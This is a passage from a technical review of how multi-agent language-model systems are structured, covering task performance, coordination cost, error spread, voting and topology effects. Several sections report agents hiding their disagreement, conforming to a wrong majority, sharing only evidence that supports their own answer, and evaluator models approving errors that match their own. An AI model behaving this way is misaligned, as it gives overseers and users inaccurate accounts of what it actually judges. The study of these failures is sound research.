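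Profiles take more work, and full agreement on them is harder to reach. If two people independently agreed on each of the five entries 90% of the time, they would produce identical profiles only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. They could see which entry they disagreed about, whereas two people who choose "centralised" and "decentralised" for MetaGPT may not know why they disagree. Extra dimensions also help little if systems rarely differ on them. Meiklejohn found that most of the best-known early systems were cooperative, role-based and static, so three of Tran and colleagues' four dimensions did little to distinguish them.

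*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes 22 systems by their architecture, the point at which the user can intervene, the number of agent calls per task and the use of tools. The coding agents of four major providers had the same profile. Each runs a loop of reasoning and tool use, delegates to subagents, sets no fixed limit on the number of calls and shows the user only the final result. Because these systems share a profile, the label "coding agent" is a useful abbreviation for it.

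The evidence for "copilot" is weaker. Weber associates the label with a router that passes each request to a specialised worker inside an existing application, while the user checks each result. Eight of the nine entries operated an existing application, but the sources described the router design for only four. Weber inferred it for two and found no information for another two. The source for the remaining entry described a different design. Weber classified all the systems alone, often from vendors' descriptions, and recommends that a second person repeat the work.

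Labels also depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. The shop's service agent may be a router with several specialists behind it. In that case the refund conversation is decentralised when viewed from outside, although the shop's part of it is centralised. Weber suggests classifying such a system by what the user deals with and recording the inner structure as a property of the workers. The customer's assistant would then count as dealing with one service agent, and the shop's profile would still record that a specialist behind that agent can pay out money.

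## How structure affects task performance

A class is more useful if it predicts how well a system performs. Kim and colleagues ran the largest test of this, giving every structure the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget. The later version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a benchmark. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks test financial analysis, office work, web research, software repair, command-line tasks and planning in the game Minecraft.

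### Two features switched on and off

The four multi-agent structures differ only in whether they have an orchestrator and whether the other agents message each other directly. The baseline is a single agent.

| | No messages between peers | Messages between peers |
|---|---|---|
| **No orchestrator** | Independent | Decentralised |
| **Orchestrator** | Centralised | Hybrid |

Comparing independent with centralised agents should isolate the effect of the orchestrator. Comparing independent with decentralised agents does not fully isolate the effect of discussion, because the three decentralised agents debate for three rounds and then vote, whereas a program joins the three independent agents' outputs end to end. A difference in performance could therefore come from the discussion or the vote.

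The budget averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A team had to use some of these tokens to coordinate, while a single agent could use all of them on the task.

### Gains in finance and losses in planning

The effect of adding agents varied enormously between benchmarks. The percentages below are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
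|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 0.349 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many websites | 0.318 | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Email, calendar and other office tasks | 0.629 | Decentralised, +5.7% | Independent, −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 0.522 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
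| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.344 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On Finance Agent, the centralised team raised the success rate from 0.349 to 0.631. In a typical run, one worker read the news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, all without waiting for each other, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Independent agents, which exchanged no messages, achieved more than two thirds of this gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from dividing the work and a smaller part from the orchestrator.

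Relative gains also look larger when the baseline is low. On Finance Agent, switching from a single agent to a centralised team raised the success rate of Google's models by 164%, from 0.280 to 0.74. OpenAI's models gained only 70%, from 0.465 to 0.79, but their teams still had the higher success rate.

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all benchmarks and structures, but the standard deviation was 37.5%, so the average is of little use to a developer.

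### Why splitting a crafting task hurts

PlanCraft asks an agent to make an object from the materials in its inventory. A single agent needs three turns to make a diorite wall. It looks up the recipe, which calls for six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid, then moves the blocks into the grid and crafts the wall.

A centralised team split this task into three assignments. One worker researched the recipe, which a single lookup returns. A second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. A third did the crafting. Only the third assignment was necessary, so the team wasted tokens on instructions and reports for the other two.

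Crafting also changes the inventory, so each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Two workers can't usefully craft at the same time, and a worker with an outdated inventory report may plan to use blocks that are gone. On PlanCraft, every kind of team performed at least 39% worse than a single agent. Independent agents had a success rate of 0.170, compared with 0.568 for the single agent.

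Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. They suggest that teams stop improving performance above about 0.40, but their own results fit this threshold poorly. Teams had their largest losses on PlanCraft and their largest gains on Finance Agent, although the two benchmarks have similar scores (0.419 and 0.407). The score also depends partly on how much performance teams had already lost on the benchmark, so it can't independently predict whether teams will help. A much better explanation for the contrast is whether the work divides into parts that agents can finish separately.

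A task with a long sequence of steps can still be divided among agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites work by Meyerson and colleagues, who completed a million-step task without an error by making each step a separate subtask. In the crafting example, the task was divided by topic, and two of the three topics needed no work.

### The cost of coordination

Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as

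O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

where T is the number of turns in which an agent reasons and responds. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team 27.7, which gives (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285%.

| Structure | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.466 | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
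| Independent | 0.370 | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 0.477 | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 0.463 | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column follows from the success rates. For independent agents, for example, it is (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466) = 1.18.

When the token budget is fixed, taking more turns leaves fewer reasoning tokens for each one. If 4,800 reasoning tokens are spread evenly, a single agent has about 670 per turn and a hybrid team about 110. Hybrid teams also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. In the error analysis, the figure for these failures was 12.4% for hybrid teams, 3.2% for decentralised teams and 1.8% for centralised teams.

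The budgets were probably less equal than the design suggests. Centralised teams and single agents succeeded at nearly the same rate, but the teams had only about a third as many successes per token. They must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, even if their reasoning tokens matched. Where teams did better, the extra computation may have contributed.

Overhead grows quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues fit the number of turns for n agents as

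T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The larger figures are extrapolations from a handful of averages. In separate tests with up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

Performance also depends on which role gets the strongest model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers for all three companies' models (0.42 to 0.37 with Anthropic's). An insurer that can afford only one expensive model might therefore do better to use it for estimating damage than for assigning work, though web research differs from claims handling.

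### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The best-known figure from this work is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. In a January 2026 post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. That is a different measure from how often a system fails, so the figure does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

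The task-level measure is a ratio of failure rates:

A_task = E_team / E_single

where E is the probability that the system fails a task. The trace-level measure instead comes from an analysis of the tokens in the execution traces, which are the records of what the agents wrote and did. It expresses the errors there as a multiple of a single agent's, so a single agent scores 1.

At trace level, the figure is 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. At task level, the average success rates in the table above give ratios of only 0.98 to 1.18. A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible at task level because single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that is 918%.

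The two measures can differ so much because a task fails only once, however many errors its trace contains. Suppose a single agent makes one mistake while pricing a damaged car and three independent agents make 17 between them. If both final estimates are wrong, the amplification is 17 at trace level and 1 at task level. If all the errors are in notes that nobody uses, both estimates may still be right.

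A third measure in the same work, factual errors, also suggests a modest effect. Teams whose agents checked each other's work, through an orchestrator or a debate, had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent agents had 4.6% more. In the statistical model of success rates, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). The 17.2 figure is a reason to add a check before combining independent agents' work, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many claims would be wrong.

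### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from the model, the task and the structure. It produced a widely repeated rule, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In the equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 · p

where p is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the mean. The effect is zero at p = 0.040/0.236 = 0.170, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. An office task that one agent completes 63% of the time lies above the line, and a financial question that it answers 35% of the time lies below.

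Giving the threshold as a single number greatly overstates its certainty. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the mean to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks (p rises from 0.004 to 0.105). Single-agent success still predicts success in general, but this may only mean that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for several.

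The equation fit less well as more data was added. With 180 configurations on four benchmarks, it explained about half the variation in success rates (R² = 0.513). With 260 configurations on six benchmarks, R² was 0.373 on held-out data. A much simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed coordination measures added very little. Each structure has a single value for overhead, efficiency and error amplification across all benchmarks, which left these measures little room to improve the fit and makes their separate effects nearly impossible to tell apart. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) adds that the equation does not separate the size of a task from the structure of the team.

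The equation is better at ranking structures within a familiar benchmark, where it correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

The two newest benchmarks contributed only 20 tasks each, so individual scores on them are very rough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved 70% of the SWE-bench tasks alone, with an interval from 50% to 90%. In 15 of 16 cases on these benchmarks, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, because a single agent that is unlucky on its 20 tasks is more likely both to score below 45% and to appear worse than the best team.

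Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, work out the size of this effect. Let β be the true change in a team's gain as single-agent ability rises, and λ the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real ability. Plotting the gain against the measured single-agent score gives a slope of

λβ − (1 − λ)

If ability has no real effect (β = 0) and a fifth of the variation is luck (λ = 0.8), the slope is still −0.2, so teams would seem to help weak agents more even though they don't.

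Another limitation is that the independent agents did not vote on a final answer, so their poor results are weak evidence about the common practice of running several copies of an agent and taking the majority answer. For the insurer, taking the middle of three damage estimates is more useful than pasting all three into one file.

### From one agent to seven

A July 2026 study, *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of different sizes on Terminal-Bench. It started with a single agent and added two agents and at least one feedback loop at each step. The team of three has a solver, a tester and a summariser. The team of five adds an explorer, which inspects the computer first, and an approver. The team of seven also separates planning from execution.

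| Agents | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini | Accuracy, GPT-5-nano | Extra output tokens, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | – |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | +100% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | +140% |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | +320% |

With GPT-5-mini, almost all of the gain came from going from one agent to three. Seven agents did worse than three, largely because an average of 50 tasks per run hit the time limit, compared with about 3 for the single agent. The gain from using three agents shrinks from 15% to 3% if a system gets partial credit for passing some of a task's tests, so the three agents may mostly have finished work that the single agent had nearly completed.

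The weaker GPT-5-nano gained almost nothing from more agents. This conflicts with a simple reading of the 45% rule, which implies that a model that solves a tenth of its tasks should have the most to gain. The success rates at which more agents help may have a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a tester can only help if it recognises a wrong answer and the solver can then fix it.

The two studies also reach different results on orchestration using the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini solved 30% of their 20 tasks alone, nearly the same as in the July study, but only 15% in a centralised team and 45% as independent agents. In the July study, a sequential team with a tester scored higher than the single agent. These teams differ in more than their graph, and 20 tasks are too few to resolve the disagreement. The July study used all 89 tasks and repeated its runs,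 but it did not hold the budget constant. The team of three used twice as many tokens as the single agent, which might have matched the team's score with the same budget.

More agents didn't make the results more reliable. Of the tasks that GPT-5-mini solved at least once, a single agent solved 42% in every run, the team of three 46% and the team of five 36%. The team of five scored lower partly because it had five runs, while most of the others had three, and it is harder to succeed in every run when there are more of them. Even so, every version failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it solved at least once.

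### Teams that serve customers

None of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks includes a customer, who may supply information late or ask for something the rules forbid. Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in October 2026 on about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They compared a single agent with a centralised team built from the same model, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third gave advice on company policy. The team could write about four times as many tokens as a single agent typically needed.

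The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. In the two combinations where single agents scored clearly below 45% and the rule predicts a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Dividing the work also did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, although that expected reduction was the main reason to think a team would help.

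Yang and Shi report that, contrary to their plan, the team's orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, so it sometimes ordered actions that did not exist. The database agent carried out only 25% of its orders exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment. The results are therefore strong evidence against this team and weaker evidence against orchestrators in general. They also suggest that the insurer could reduce such errors by giving any agent that assigns work an exact list of what the others can do.

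### A team compared with a vote

A team of five that debates for three rounds makes 15 model calls, and comparing it with one answer from one agent gives the team a large advantage. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers the same tokens would buy. For K agents and T rounds, the number is

k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. The second term arises because agents read each other's answers from the previous round. If answers make up a fifth of the tokens, a debate of five agents over three rounds costs as much as 15 + 2 × 20 × 0.2 = 23 separate answers.

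Many apparent gains from using a team of agents disappear when the team is compared with a fairer baseline that also combines several answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported such a baseline. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the baseline. One of the studies tested 14 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five agents' opening answers 74.7%, so the debate lowered the accuracy that voting alone had achieved. Six of the nine studies were designed to challenge multi-agent claims, so these proportions can't be generalized to the whole literature.

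According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication between agents can still help when they hold different information, when an outside check such as a software test can reject bad changes, or when different models make different mistakes. Insurance claims processing mostly fits the first case, since the policy check uses the policy database and the damage estimate uses repair prices.

Agents need different information to achieve the first kind of gain, but having it isn't enough. In a test with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, five agents each saw part of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. After a debate, they chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly in 92.5% of cases and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The debating agents rarely passed on everything they knew. A stronger model would probably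 share more, but when the evidence fits in one context window, a single agent doesn't need to share it at all.

Theory has not resolved the dispute either. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes two arguments. One is that a single agent uses information more efficiently, because every summary passed between agents can lose some of it. The other is that a team's advantage grows with the number of steps and parallel parts in a task. The arguments hold different quantities fixed, so both can be right about different tasks.

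### Stronger models and faster teams

Most of the models Kim and colleagues tested date from 2025, and later models are much stronger. The researchers also tested three somewhat newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2's best team scored 6.7% higher than the model did alone, while the best teams for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 40% higher. The gains differed mainly because the Gemini models did worse alone, as the best teams for all three models scored between 0.48 and 0.50. The equation predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three models, but a centralised or decentralised team won each time.

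With the models of late 2026, structure often has little effect on the quality of results. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compares how well single agents and teams of agents plan power systems at the lowest cost. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent and the team chose equally expensive plans for five of eight systems, and the team's plans were slightly more expensive for the other three.

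The clearest remaining advantage of teams is speed. In *RoboTeam* (2026), agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol control groups of robot arms. A single agent and three kinds of team each completed between 27 and 29 tasks when they had enough time. Within six hours, the teams completed 22 or 23 tasks, while the single agent completed 14. On the tasks with the most arms, the median time was 22.0 hours for the single agent and 5.5 hours for a hierarchical team.

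That hierarchical team used 1.9 times as many tokens as an adaptive team, which creates extra agents only when there is work to share. In the median task, the adaptive team exchanged 184 messages and the hierarchical team exchanged 471. The adaptive team was only slightly slower. An insurer could apply the same rule by using one estimator agent for a single car and adding more after a hailstorm, when hundreds of cars need separate estimates.

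## How errors and false agreement spread through different structures

A team's success rate doesn't show how errors spread between its agents. In the claims system, one misread date reaches every other agent, and whether it leads to a wrongly refused claim depends on how the agents are linked and what each one does with the date. Some arithmetic shows how much the arrangement of links alone can change the outcome.

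### Chains multiply errors and votes can cancel them

Suppose five agents work in a chain and each does its own step correctly 95% of the time. The result is right with probability

0.95⁵ = 0.774

This assumes that errors are independent, that any one error makes the final result wrong, and that no later agent corrects it. The same chain would get 95.1% of cases right if each step were 99% reliable, and 32.8% if each were 80% reliable.

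A majority vote can cancel errors instead, as in the earlier example of three agents judging whether a car is a write-off. With five agents that are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

If five agents are each right 80% of the time and always err on the same questions, the majority is also right 80% of the time. Real groups fall somewhere between this and the 94.2% that independent errors would give. If the agents' errors coincided on half of the questions and were independent on the other half, the majority would be right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.942 = 87.1% of the time.

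Voting makes results worse on questions that most voters get wrong. Five independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time. Even when agents average 80% accuracy across all questions, adding voters can therefore lower accuracy on the hard ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that language-model agents often share training data and fail in similar ways, which breaks the assumption in classical voting theory that voters err independently. It also notes that nobody has extended this theory to pipelines, delegation and debate, so the behaviour of these structures has to be measured.

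### Where failures arise

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in more than 1,600 execution records from seven frameworks into 14 types. They had developed these types by reading 150 records closely. Faults in system design, such as an agent departing from its task or losing the conversation history, made up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's input or failed to ask for clarification. The remaining 23.5% were missing or inadequate checks of the result.

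The categories describe the kind of fault, not how far its effects spread, so the other two thirds or so of failures may also have spread beyond one agent. If a checker approves a letter with the wrong accident date, the failure may count as a poor check even though the error began at intake.

Later work found that the list covers some systems better than others. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 63% were of types with no counterpart among the 14. However, the older list makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in the systems studied for the list shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the list's types, such as a reset of the shared conversation, don't arise between agents with separate contexts, like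 those of the insurer and the repair firm.

*AgentAsk* (2025) examined 824 execution logs message by message and concluded that errors passing down a chain are a root cause of failure. The annotators agreed closely on their labels (Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for several annotators, was 0.84). But labelling a message as faulty doesn't prove that the run would have succeeded if the message had been right. Testing this would require correcting the message and running the system again. The cause of a failure is also harder to identify in longer runs because, as Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, an error's origin becomes obscured after the error has passed through several rounds.

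### A wrong first answer in a three-agent chain

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) traced errors through a chain of a planner, an executor and a critic. The planner answered a multiple-choice question first, then the executor and the critic each saw the earlier output and could keep or change the answer. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions.

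The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8%, for Gemini on programming questions, to 40.5%, for GPT-4o on questions from standardised exams. Barrak calls this rate the strongest predictor of whether the chain fails. That is plausible, but the method favours this conclusion because Barrak attributes the failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong, even if the other two would have missed the question without seeing the planner's answer. The "plan" is also just one letter, whereas a later agent may be able to follow part of a real plan.

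The chain also corrected more errors than one would expect from the repair rates of 1% to 10% that Barrak reports for the later agents. With GPT-4o as planner, the first answer to the exam questions was wrong in 213 of 526 runs, but only 84 runs ended with a wrong answer, as calculated from the accuracy figures. The later agents therefore reduced the number of wrong answers by about 60%, and the published repair rates are probably shares of all runs rather than of the errors.

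The number of errors a chain removed depended on its models. A chain of three GPT-4o agents with structured handoffs answered 77.2% of the exam questions correctly, while a chain of GPT-4o followed by Claude and Gemini answered 90.9%. Gemini, the best of the three models, scored 92.4% alone, slightly higher than the mixed chain.

### Different models, same mistakes

Developers often use models from several companies in the hope that their errors will differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. It was 42% among 349 models on a leaderboard with more options per question,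 compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing weak models with stronger ones in a vote therefore reduces errors but tends to make the remaining errors more similar.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The voting formula depends on how often they are wrong about the same question, so the figure can't be used in it directly. Both rates matter when there are many possible answers. If three of five damage estimators are wrong but give different figures, the correct figure wins with two votes. If all three give the same wrong figure, that figure wins by three votes to two.

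*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows a similar problem with 15 models. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The vote could have done worse partly because it included weaker models, and the best model can't be identified until after the test. The 87% agreement on wrong answers is more direct evidence that asking a second or third model often repeats the same misconception.

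Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was stronger for models from the same company. If the insurer's decision writer and its evaluator run on the same model, the evaluator may approve a faulty letter because it makes the same mistake as the writer.

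### Agents that give way to a majority

Agents that start with different answers can also lose their independence during the run. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people answer easy questions after hearing others all give the same wrong answer, and they gave that answer too about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts the test for language models by showing each model seven earlier participants who all chose the same wrong option.

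An agent that gives in to a wrong majority may still hold the information that would have corrected the group. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that agents that gave in still represented their original premise. So a transcript in which every agent agrees is weak evidence that no agent had reason to object.

Following a majority can improve or worsen an agent's answer. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) separates the two cases by comparing the majority's answer with the agent's previous one. Groups gained more from discussion when agents moved to a better answer than when they moved to a worse one. A move to a worse answer could quickly erase the group's best information, especially in groups of language models.

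Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model when a group can recover from a wrong majority. Their model has three rates:

- c is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the probability that an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately.
- γ is the net rate at which agents that see open disagreement move to the right answer instead of away from it.

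If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the share of agents with the right answer is multiplied in each round by

Λ = 1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The correct minority grows if Λ is greater than 1, which requires c to be below a critical rate

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Suppose a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, so that c* = 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, the correct minority grows by 16% a round. If they hide it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17% a round and eventually disappears.

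Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by comparing what each agent told the group with its private answer to a separate question. The clues to the right answer were spread among the agents. As the theoretical model predicts, discussion helped less the further c rose above c*. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement, while telling them to value cohesion increased it.

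Models that reason at length before answering hid disagreement less often than the others, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily, which lowered c*. They stayed above the critical rate under every instruction. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Switching their reasoning off increased the gain from discussion.

The evidence for the model is good but incomplete. In a follow-up, agents that always repeated the majority's answer gained almost nothing from discussion, which suggests that hidden disagreement is a cause. But preventing agents from hiding disagreement helped only one of the four language models tested, GPT-4o-mini, because the others' public and private answers already matched. The predicted pattern was also unclear on one of the outside benchmarks. Finally, the private answers are themselves outputs and may not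 reveal what a language model "believes" in any deeper sense.

Hidden disagreement may help explain why a debate can score below a simple vote over the same agents' opening answers. It also occurs outside debates. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents that criticised each other's forecasts dropped a correct minority view. In another case, a chain produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had substance.

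### One faulty member or one lost message

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of structures with a faulty member. The researchers made one agent unreliable, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Hierarchical systems lost the least performance and chains the most. The results are dated, since the study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

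A much larger test two years later seems to reverse that ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the agents intact but dropped, delayed, truncated or corrupted the messages between them. They tested three newer models on 100 tasks, in more than 29,000 runs.

| Structure | Design in the 2024 test | Performance lost with a faulty agent | Design in the 2026 test | Success with a faulty message |
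|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Messages go one way down a line | 23.7% | Planner, worker, verifier, decision agent | 3.3% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages as peers | 10.5% | The same chain, plus a direct link from the worker to the decision agent | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | A higher agent sees several versions of the answer | 5.5% | A supervisor with one worker | 3.2% |

The two tests use the same names for different structures. The hierarchical systems of 2024 included a debate in which a judge agent could compare a faulty debater's answer with a sound one. In the chains, the faulty agent was the coder, and no second coder wrote another version. The 2026 hierarchy had only one worker, while the flat system had a second route for the worker's evidence. In both tests, the structure that gave the final agent a second source was the most resilient.

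When Zhou and colleagues blocked the handoff of finished evidence, the flat system succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two. When they blocked an earlier message, such as the request to the worker, the three structures differed by less than 0.7 points, because the flat system's spare route had nothing to carry. A chain could also recover if it had time to make another observation. In one set of website administration tasks, 82 of 110 runs that lost an observation received a later one, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

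The gap between 53% and 3% still overstates how much a flat structure would help in general, because the extra link carried an undamaged copy of exactly the evidence that the fault had removed or altered. Some tasks also counted a correct answer as a failure if the required evidence hadn't arrived, so a chain that lost that evidence was almost certain to be marked as failing.

Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. Among failures with full records, those caused by a lost evidence handoff always gave an immediate sign, but 76.2% of those caused by a message with missing parts gave none, and the system kept running. In the insurer's case, a damage estimate that never arrives would be easier to notice than one that arrives without its second page.

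How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted errors in star-shaped systems and found that they spread further from the central agent than from an outer one, whose errors spread only if the central agent adopted them. Adding links can give agents a second source of information, but it also gives errors more routes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) treats this trade-off as a search for a graph that is reliable in normal use and also keeps errors from spreading. Such a graph may not exist for a given number of agents.

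### Whether only topology matters

The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the safety of a multi-agent system depends on its interaction topology and not on the scale or alignment of its models. Scale means the number of parameters in a model, and alignment means training or instructing it to behave as intended. The paper's definition of topology includes the order in which agents speak and the way the system combines their answers, so it covers part of what this classification calls control flow.

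They tested the claim on 5,760 invented credit applications, covering every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents with fixed instructions assessed each application: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the sequential arrangement, each agent saw all the earlier assessments and the last one decided. In the parallel arrangement, the four assessed the application separately and a fifth agent, the judge, decided.

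Ordering instability means that the outcome changes when the same agents speak in a different order.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | About 21 points |

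These figures come from the appendix, and the main text gives narrower ranges. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first. An applicant's chance of a loan could thus depend on who speaks first, which has nothing to do with the applicant.

In an information cascade, later agents follow earlier judgments even when the evidence supports a different answer. Agents based on the small model agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while those based on the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. High agreement alone doesn't prove a cascade, because four capable agents may reach the same decision separately. A stronger test would compare these agreement rates with how often the same agents agree when they can't see each other's answers. Still, the first speaker influenced the large models' approval rates, which suggests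 that some of the agreement came from following earlier judgments.

Functional collapse means that a system looks fair because it no longer performs its task. In the parallel arrangement, the small model approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Differences between demographic groups nearly disappeared, but the model also barely distinguished good risks from bad ones.

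In response to the objection that better alignment would solve these problems, Bajaj and colleagues point out that the agents and their instructions were identical in every order. Something other than the individual agents must therefore explain the variation. This is a good argument that topology matters, but it doesn't show that only topology matters, because an experiment that holds alignment fixed can't measure the effect of changing it.

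Changing the model's size made a large difference. The range of results across orders was almost three times as wide for the small Llama model as for the large one. Functional collapse disappeared with the large model, which approved 75% of low-credit applicants and 90% of high-credit ones in the parallel arrangement. Larger models may well strengthen cascades, which would also be an effect of scale. Changing the order moves roles within a chain without changing its shape, so the results reflect what each role emphasises as well as the graph.

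There is other strong evidence that structure matters. Among faulty runs that Zhou and colleagues could match across all their conditions, switching to the flat structure corrected 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching models corrected 0.2% to 4.5%. This test was likely to favor changes in structure, because no model can use evidence that never reaches it. Cemri and colleagues improved results by up to 15.6% by redesigning systems without changing the model.

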